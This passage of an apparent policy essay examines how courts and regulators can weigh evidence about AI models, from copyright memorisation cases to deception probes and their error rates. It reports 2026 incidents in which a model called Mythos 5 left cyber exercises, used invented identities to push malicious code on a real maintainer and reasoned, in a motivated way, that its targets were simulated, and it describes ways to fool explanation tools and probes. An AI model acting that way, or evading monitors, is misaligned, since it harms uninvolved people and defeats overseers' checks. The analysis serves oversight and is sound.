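In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, with web search switched off. The replies contained recognisable lyrics, often with mistakes. Munich's regional court compared the replies with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised the songs (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The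 judges thought the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the replies. To show how a user could do this, it gave the model a 13-part riddle whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. One part was "write the result of 6 times 6 as a number". The court thought the example helped GEMA, because GEMA's questions were nothing like the riddle.

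OpenAI also argued that nobody could identify a set of data in the model that embodied the lyrics. The court held that it was enough that the model could generate the lyrics recognisably. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the original recording but still counts as a copy, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

The court therefore used behavioural evidence to infer what was inside the model. That is reasonable for a claim that something is present, since a model that reproduces a long text from its training data must contain the information needed to do so. Whether that information amounts to a "copy" is a legal question. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticises the court for inferring a copy from short fragments of text, and considers the judgment an example of lawyers and technologists misunderstanding each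 other.

The same kind of evidence is much weaker when the model does not produce the text. In Kadrey v. Meta, a US case from June 2025, an expert tried to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the plaintiffs' books, using prompts meant to draw out memorised text. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), no model produced more than fifty words and punctuation marks, and the court found that people could not use Llama to read the books. A month earlier, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues had examined the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from many books. They found that it had memorised large parts of the first Harry Potter novel but little of most other books. The novel was not one of the works in the case, but the study suggests that a court should ask how hard an expert searched before it accepts that a model does not contain a text.

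In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had imported. The court did not have to settle a technical dispute about the weights because, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides agreed that the weights do not store visual information from the training images.

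Getty argued that the model didn't have to contain a copy, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The judge rejected this, saying that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). The claim failed because the model had never contained one.

In the Getty case, the two companies agreed, for the purposes of that lawsuit, that the model's weights contain no copies of training images. A regulator who cited the London ruling as proof that image models never memorise would be relying on that agreement, not on a finding the court made after examining the evidence. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

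Neither ruling is final. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a law firm's case tracker entry, lists the German case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. In December 2025, the London judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* notes that Getty never argued that the model contains a copy of its works. The appeal is therefore unlikely to reveal much about the weights either.

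### How a probe and a circuit would fare under Daubert

No court appears to have published a ruling on whether an expert may testify about a probe, a feature or a circuit. If a developer or its opponent offered such testimony in an American federal court, the judge would probably start with the five Daubert factors.

**Testing.** Researchers can test a deception probe on labelled examples it has not seen, although someone has to decide which examples count as deception. They can test a circuit by switching off its components. Passing such a test may not prove much, as Wu and colleagues found with the network that combined shuffles.

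**Peer review.** Both methods have a large published literature. The particular probe or circuit in the case might have none, if a developer built it for one model and kept the details private. Two conflicting explanations of the shuffle network have also both passed peer review.

**Error rate.** The two methods differ most here. Anyone with the test set can calculate how often a probe raises false alarms or misses cases, and the parties would argue about whether those rates apply outside the test set. A circuit has no comparable figure, because researchers have not agreed what makes a circuit wrong. An expert could report how often the search method recovers circuits already known, or how often other analysts would reach the same conclusion. Mahale's flip rate would be damaging in cross-examination, even after allowing for circuit size.

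No recognised standard specifies which layer an analyst should probe, where to set the threshold or how large a circuit should be. An opposing lawyer would ask how many settings the expert had tried.

**General acceptance.** Interpretability researchers accept both as research tools but do not generally accept either as proof of why a commercial model produced a particular output. An opposing lawyer could quote Google DeepMind's doubts about existing techniques.

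A judge could reasonably allow an expert to testify that a probe's score was unusually high on a disputed reply, if the expert had measured the probe's error rates on similar conversations with the same version of the model. The judge should not let the expert conclude from the score that the model lied. Testimony about a circuit would be most defensible if it described one intervention, such as "when we disabled these components, the refusal disappeared in 90 of 100 repeats". The judge should exclude testimony that the circuit is *the* reason for the refusal, because the expert could not rule out a different circuit that explains it equally well.

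Many such disputes would be about validity as applied. A probe might work well on short English chats but provide a court with no evidence about an agent that spent nine hours writing code.

### What regulators could borrow

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, an American judge can appoint an expert rather than rely only on those the parties hire. In the 1990s, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. After about two years, they reported that the evidence did not show that the implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. Judges seldom use this power. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed an expert. They worried about interfering with a system in which each side presents its own case, and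 often realised too late that they needed help.

Regulators have less reason than courts to avoid appointing their own experts, since nobody expects regulators to be passive. If the European Commission appointed an expert at the start of an investigation, that expert could specify which activations the developer must save before retiring or retraining the model.

English courts can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. Judges can then question the experts side by side. This procedure would suit interpretability particularly well. If two analysts found different circuits, a regulator could not judge between their diagrams, but might learn from a joint statement that one analyst's circuit had 100 connections and the other's had 5,000. The regulator could then ask both analysts for circuits of the same size. The weakness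 of a joint statement, as the Getty case illustrates, is that experts can agree on something incomplete, and nobody in the room has a reason to challenge it.

Teaching judges the basic science also helps, if the teacher has no stake in the case. In 2017, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh began publishing short primers for British judges, written by scientists and reviewed by judges. The primer on identifying people by the way they walk describes the scientific support for the technique as extremely limited. American judges have had the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence since 1994, with chapters on subjects such as statistics and DNA. With a similar primer on probes and circuits, regulators would not have to learn the basics from the companies they are investigating, but it would need frequent revision, since one written in 2024 would not have covered NLAs.

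### Where the comparison with a trial breaks down

A regulator would be wrong to wait for evidence that a court would accept as proof, because it often has to act before any harm happens and can change its mind as evidence arrives. A court usually gives a final answer about harm that has already happened.

The difference is clearest in terms of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm if the regulator wrongly leaves it alone, and $C$ the cost of restricting it needlessly. On these costs alone, restricting the model is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

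$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If missing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one are equally bad, the threshold for a delay is a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. If missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, so a probe result too weak to win a lawsuit could justify a short delay. The threshold also depends on the measure. A faint signal is enough to ask a developer for more documents, because the request does little harm if the model is safe, but a public accusation of deception should require much stronger evidence.

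American judges also use Daubert to decide whether jurors may hear expert evidence at all, because they fear that jurors will give bad science too much weight. Regulators have no jury, so they could use the same five questions to decide how much to rely on a finding instead of whether to look at it. But regulators are no better than jurors at spotting a confident overstatement, so the rules on how experts word their conclusions and the demand for measured error rates should still apply in full.

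Companies can also challenge a regulator's decisions in court. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this made bacteria more resistant in humans. The court accepted that authorities may act on a risk before anyone has fully demonstrated it, as long as they rely on scientific evidence rather than conjecture. If the European Commission restricted a model because of what researchers had found in its activations, it would probably not have to prove that the model was dangerous, but it would have to show that the method measured something real and explain why the result made the risk more than hypothetical.

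## When the developer supplies the evidence: the Mythos 5 investigations of 2026

A regulator that wants evidence from inside a model usually has to get it from the company it is investigating. The question of how far outsiders can check that evidence became a practical one in 2026, when Anthropic and a government institute investigated the same incident and published their conclusions on the same day.

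### The incident and the question it raised

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm.

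Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were simulated, it was mistaken about where it was, and sealing off test networks would solve much of the problem. If it recognised that they might be real and carried on, the fault could reappear on any hard task. In August, AISI described its evidence as mixed and could not say which explanation was true.

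Both investigators had something to lose from the answer. Anthropic had built the model, and AISI had designed the test, whose instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution in some runs.

### Two reports on one day

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October. Its main experiment used replays, in which investigators restart the model from a chosen point in the recorded session, with the internet simulated, to see whether it repeats its actions. The news site Bot Mutiny reports the results in *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the session, but in 13% when Anthropic rewrote the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when edits showed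 that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" kept it going.

These findings all rest on transcripts, and Bot Mutiny's account of the methods and their limits mentions no activation readings. In September, Anthropic reported activation evidence about Mythos 5, but from a different incident.

A model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. For AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each version, they let the model resume its task with simulated tools, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

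With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that real people would be harmed. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others.

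Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, although the year was 2026. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also allowed the model to continue.

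Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they say their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that everything around it is simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while targeting a real person. Models also make such statements outside tests. OpenAI found that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.

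The two reports seem to conflict on whether warnings work. One edit cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 additions had no effect in AISI's. Timing probably explains much of the difference. AISI made its additions when the model was about to submit its code, and Anthropic's late edits also had little effect. Another difference is that Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI changed the information available to it. Depending on the experiment, a regulator who had seen only one could easily have concluded that Mythos 5 heeds warnings or that it ignores them.

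The reports are also less independent than their separate publication suggests. The teams shared and discussed findings while they worked. AISI used Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was also one of the models under test, to run its simulated scenarios and classify the results. Still, AISI had access to the models' full written reasoning, so its report is much more than a review of Anthropic's.

### Why newer models behaved better

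Both organisations found that newer Anthropic models attacked less often. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September: severely harmful action in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% | not reported |
| Anthropic, October: began the attack when replayed from an early point | 83% | not reported | 0% to 13% | 0% to 13% |
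| AISI, October: tried to deliver malicious code, across 100 simulated scenarios | 60% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |

A company could truthfully tell its board that Mythos 5.1 does this sort of thing in about a third of cases, or in one case out of 300, depending on which test it cites. The tests measure different actions from different starting points, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

The organisations disagree about why the newer models behaved well, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned it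 much more often.

Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. In September it reported that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that result doesn't show how much of the improvement in AISI's scenarios came from training.

Evidence from inside the models could help test AISI's alternative explanation. Researchers had already steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting it was in a test, and it misbehaved more. Someone could do the same with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in AISI's scenarios. If the attacks stayed rare, that explanation would look much weaker. Outsiders would need access to the models' activations to run this experiment, so for now it depends largely on Anthropic.

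Anthropic does measure evaluation awareness internally. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test influenced a choice the model made. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. This is a fair objection because an overseer needs that estimate to decide how far to trust good test results.

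### What the activations added

The September report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during the company's own cyber tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

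On 30 July, Anthropic had described three of these cases more mildly, as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the Mythos 5 system card, published before the AISI incident, Anthropic had written that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. That finding came from other tests, so it doesn't strictly contradict the July account. But a regulator who relied on the system card would have formed a very different view of the model from one who relied on the July post, though Anthropic wrote both.

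Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind came from transcripts. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received from its tools, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs after only 1% of its actions.

The investigators also added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. When the investigators asked the model whether it might be doing real harm, it wrote that it might be in 27% of answers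 if they described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

To examine the activations, the team used NLAs and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present, though both tools analyze the same activations. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state did. The team found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

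The question was about the model's internal state, but the evidence from inside the model contributed least to the answer. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. But the company also found in tests that monitors reading a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Overseers therefore have good reason to want methods that don't depend on the model's own account, even though the current ones are weak.

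### What the European Commission could conclude

The European Commission may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that got out of the companies' own tests, so the September assessment is probably more relevant to those proceedings than either October report. Whatever the Commission's legal powers, much of the existing evidence about what Mythos 5 was "thinking" comes from Anthropic.

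The Commission could safely conclude that Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real targets in several tests, and that in replays it often continued when its surroundings suggested the targets were real. The developer and a second organisation both found this, using different methods. The Commission could also conclude that a model's statement that its targets are simulated is a poor defence, because both organisations found the reasoning behind such statements biased.

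An overseer should not conclude from these reports that Mythos 5 *knew* it was attacking real people. AISI's direct questions show what the model would answer if asked, which may differ from anything it represented while it worked, and the activation evidence is too weak to settle this. The reports also do not show that Anthropic has fixed the problem, or how often any of these models would act this way outside a cybersecurity exercise.

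The Commission should be just as careful with general assurances. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog quotes Anthropic's conclusion in April that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". By September, the company reported that its pre-release audits of later models had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it had now found. The two statements concern different models, but the April conclusion relied on the same kind of audit.

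### Explanations from people with a stake in them

Nothing in the Mythos 5 reports suggests that Anthropic tampered with evidence, and the September assessment is more critical of the company than its July post was. The structural problem is that the developer holds the model, chooses the method and decides which results to publish. Earlier research on explanations shows how a less scrupulous company could misuse that position.

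In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that explain a decision by altering the input many times and measuring how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a model can be built to detect them. Slack's team built one that decided by race when given a real defendant's record and by an irrelevant factor when it detected an altered one. The tools then mostly identified the irrelevant factor as the basis for the model's decisions. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test misleads its evaluators in the same way.

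Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company in a dispute with the person receiving an explanation can get a favorable one without any trick. It can choose the explanation method and settings that suit it, because different methods give different answers about the same decision and usually nobody can establish which is correct. The researchers concluded that such explanations cannot do what the law expects of them when the two sides' interests conflict.

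In 2023, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer published a defence against the first kind of deception. It detects models that treat altered inputs differently. But tools for looking inside a model are vulnerable too. That same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built image networks that behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary pictures when researchers tried to visualise what a component responded to. Luke Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could disguise harmful requests so that probes for harmfulness often caught none of them, while the language model still complied about 90% of the time. Training a model against an internal measure can also make that measure unreliable.

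Selection is simpler than any of these attacks and much harder to prove. Suppose a dangerous model would look safe in 20% of defensible analyses. A developer that runs ten independent analyses has a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of getting at least one reassuring result to publish. Analyses of one model are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. But an overseer who sees only the published analysis has no way to tell whether it was the first or the tenth. The developer may not be acting in bad faith, either, since a team can easily persuade itself that the nine alarming runs had something wrong with them.

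Selection also affects ordinary transcripts. OpenAI's report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning, according to the LessWrong post *openai offers straight laced postmortem*. METR's report on the same incident did quote it, but readers of OpenAI's report had to rely on the company's paraphrase.

### What would make the evidence safer to rely on

Independent replication is the best remedy where outsiders can do it, and they can partly do it for behaviour. Anthropic published the full transcript of Mythos 5's package upload, so anyone can check whether the model's reasoning was as biased as the company claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can measure how often the method goes wrong. But outsiders cannot use these to check the activation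 findings about Mythos 5, because they would need the model's activations.

Access agreements can fill some of that gap. Anthropic has signed one with the evaluation group METR for an investigation that will initially run for eight weeks, compared with six days for METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's announcement does not mention activations. AISI is separately giving METR its own transcripts for another review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation.

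The agreement required Anthropic to give METR the whole set of transcripts instead of a selection, and this soon exposed a gap in the company's own search. That search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch while assembling files for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

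Such agreements last only as long as the developer wants them to. Extending METR's requires Anthropic's consent. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. A pause was reasonable on safety grounds after the summer's incidents, and AISI later tested Mythos 5.1 for its October report. But a review after release cannot inform the decision to release. The law should guarantee access if overseers are going to depend on it.

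Investigators can't plan the analysis of an incident before it happens, but before they examine the activations, they can write down which layers and tools they will use and what result would count for or against the claim that the model knew its targets were real. This would matter most for evidence like the NLA readings, since Anthropic says that interpretability results are sensitive to implementation details. A written plan would also have improved AISI's report. AISI's researchers drew up their list of invalid reasons after reading the models' answers, which is sensible in a first investigation, but the list may fit the model that inspired most of it better than it fits the others. Applying the same list to fresh scenarios would be a fairer comparison. Investigators should still be free to follow up surprises, as long as they mark in the report which analyses they added later.

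Disclosing null results would take less effort than any other remedy and do the most to counter selective reporting. Anthropic already discloses some, reporting that it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning and that stronger signs that a situation was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did. An overseer also needs to know how many analyses the company ran. A log of every tool applied to an incident, with the layer, the tokens and the outcome, would let a regulator see whether "weakly suggested" summarises two readings out of three or two out of 50. The company's software would have to generate the log, rather than staff compiling it from memory, and someone outside the company would have to be able to inspect it.

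Developers can reasonably reply that they alone now have the models, the tools and the people who can use them, and that a flawed analysis is more useful to the public than silence. The Mythos 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic studied the model's training, which AISI could not do. Anthropic also blames the July mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly, and if it had waited for a full analysis, the public would have learned of the attacks about six weeks later. If a regulator treated every early error as deception, companies would learn to publish less.

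That reply supports publication, but it gives overseers no reason to accept the developer's interpretation along with the facts. The July post was valuable because it revealed that Claude had attacked real systems. That finding has held up, but the post's account of what the models believed, which outsiders were least able to check, proved wrong. Regulators could reasonably require companies to report the facts of an incident within days and to preserve the model and its activations, while allowing them more time to explain the model's reasoning. A company that corrected its own explanation, as Anthropic did, should get credit for that when a regulator decides on a penalty.

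## Which claims each kind of evidence can support, and how to word them

The table covers six kinds of mechanistic evidence about a model. For each, it gives the strongest claim an overseer should accept, the claim people tend to make instead, and a check to demand. Several of the checks come from Lan and colleagues, who list a known pitfall for each method.

| Evidence | What it measures | Strongest claim it supports | Usual overclaim | Check to demand |
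|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | How closely activations resemble those from labelled examples | "This reply scored higher than 99% of honest replies in the test set" | "The model lied" | Error rates on honest and dishonest replies from the same kind of use |
| Labelled feature | How active one direction is | "A pattern usually active on text about secrecy was active here" | "The model was hiding something" | How often the feature is active with the concept present and with it absent |
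| Circuit | Which components reproduce a behaviour on chosen prompts | "These components reproduce most of the behaviour on these prompts" | "This is why the model does it" | A second analyst's circuit of the same size, and fresh prompts |
| Patching or steering result | How the output changes when researchers alter activations | "This change reduced refusals from 90% to 20% on these prompts" | "This component controls refusal" | Several sets of prompts, and a random change of equal size |
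| Text explanation | What one model writes about an activation so that another can rebuild it | "The explanations mentioned testing more often in set A than in set B" | "The model thought: this is a test" | Every explanation generated, and support from a different method |
| Before/after-training comparison | How a score, feature or circuit differs between two versions | "This signal grew between version 1 and version 2" | "Safety training removed the bad goal" | Proof that the tool works equally well on both versions |

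Vaguer wording does not make an unstable result reliable. Mahale reduced the circuit-based statement for an affected person to one of two options, and 39.5% of pairs of analyses still disagreed.

For text explanations, an overseer should also ask whether the tool produced the point unprompted or in response to a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions that answer questions about activations, and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10%. They give more weight to unprompted descriptions because a question gives the tool a cue for a plausible guess.

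The evaluation-awareness measure flagged 4% of internal coding sessions, which serves as a rough baseline, and its reading exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But the baseline comes from only 50 sessions, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%, and a report should not present a reading of 6% as a finding.

In a before/after comparison, a deception probe may give lower scores after safety training because the model deceives less, or because training changed the pattern the probe was built to read. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by testing the probe on known lies from the new version. To show that a particular part of the training caused the change, the developer would have to train another version without that part.

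### How often a flag is right

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a simple probe detected 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate. Seth and Sankarapu cite the result as evidence that methods for checking for hidden deception already exist.

The two percentages come from different data. The deceptive responses came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive. The 1% is the share of ordinary replies that the probe flagged in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as writing tips and factual questions. It doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest reply in a tense conversation about fraud, which is where an overseer would want to use the probe.

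Even if both figures held everywhere, most flags could be wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive and the overseer runs the probe on 100,000 responses. It catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged responses, or about 9%, are deceptive.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of responses that are deceptive (the prevalence), $s$ the share of those that the probe catches (its recall) and $f$ the share of honest responses that it flags, then

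$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Deceptive responses | 95% caught, 1% false positives | 73% caught, 1% false positives | 73% caught, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 89% | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 42% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A developer could truthfully call the probe in the worked example 99% accurate, since it classifies about 99,000 of the 100,000 responses correctly, even though nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Assuming from the accuracy figure that a flag is probably right is the base-rate fallacy. Courts face the same problem when assessing people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major studies of tools for predicting violence before trial rarely report how often a "high-risk" flag is right.

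The flags are still useful. An investigator reading responses at random would find one deceptive response per thousand, but an investigator reading only flagged responses would find one in about 12.

Nobody knows the real prevalence of misbehaviour in a commercial model, so a report should show a monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are right) at several possible prevalences. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict bad actions before a model takes them, calculates precision at a prevalence of 8%. This is the rate of malicious requests from users, which the paper uses as the closest available stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models. The paper calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met both conditions would wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless cases.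 With the same error rates at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

### What happens outside the test data

The middle column of the table uses a corrected figure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce the 2025 result at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't match the published method. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, but the published method scored each reply by the average of its token scores. With the threshold set as the published method describes, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

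That correction hardly changes how far to trust a flag, but it matters a lot for trusting the absence of one, because the probe now misses 27 of every 100 deceptive responses instead of four. A rise in the false positive rate hardly affects trust in the absence of a flag but greatly reduces trust in a flag. If 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, an increase from 1% to 5% cuts the share of flags that are correct from 7% to 1.4%.

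Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie. One kind, for example, believed that the user was a woman and chose feminine word endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing would give 0.5. For the 2025 type of probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. A detector that flagged 1% of honest replies would score 0.52 if it caught only 5% of lies. The probe's scores still ranked lies above honest replies about 75% of the time, so some of the failure came from a threshold that did not suit the new setting.

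Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in a newer paper, *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, and their largest probe combined information from several layers and many tokens. They tested it on Cooney and colleagues' kind of problem, using two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One model was lying and the other was telling the truth, so the words alone could not separate them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials as lies.

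This shows that the earlier failure was not a limit on probes in general. But if an overseer ran the new probe on a population with 1 lie in 1,000, only 3% of its flags would be right. In a targeted audit where one in ten of the suspected models had the goal, about 78% would be right.

The probe also detects something narrower than deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as a statement the model believes to be false, which excludes true but misleading statements. Most of their training examples are artificial. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which analysed 2,000 probes, found that different kinds of deception need different probes. On one set of lies about known facts, choosing a better-matched probe raised the chance of ranking a lie above an honest reply from 37%, which is worse than guessing, to 70%.

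Error rates also depend on correctly labelled test cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit without being aware of the reason. A deception detector that did not flag the model would be wrong in the first case and right in the second. Until researchers can tell which case it is, they can't score the detector's result as right or wrong.

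### What an empty search shows

Suppose an auditor checks 300 independent conversations and detects no deception. If the detector is perfect, the 3/n rule for error-free forensic tests also applies, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of deception is below about 1%.

A detector that catches only a share $s$ of deceptive conversations gives a weaker bound. After $n$ clean results, the upper limit on the true rate is

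$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

For 300 conversations, a detector that catches half the cases gives a limit of about 2%. If it catches only 5%, as the probe may have done on the trained liars, the limit rises to 20%.

An overseer should also ask how a developer got zero detections. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would flag three of 300 honest conversations on average, and would flag none only about one time in 20. If a developer reports no detections from such a probe, someone may have raised the threshold or dismissed the flags after reading them. Either can be legitimate, but the value of $s$ must then account for the cases lost at that step.

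Testing for rarer behaviour requires many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, but that the same assurance for a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 trials. Kaur also calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by a factor of about 14, but in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A clean run that is good evidence about common faults can therefore be almost worthless for rare ones.

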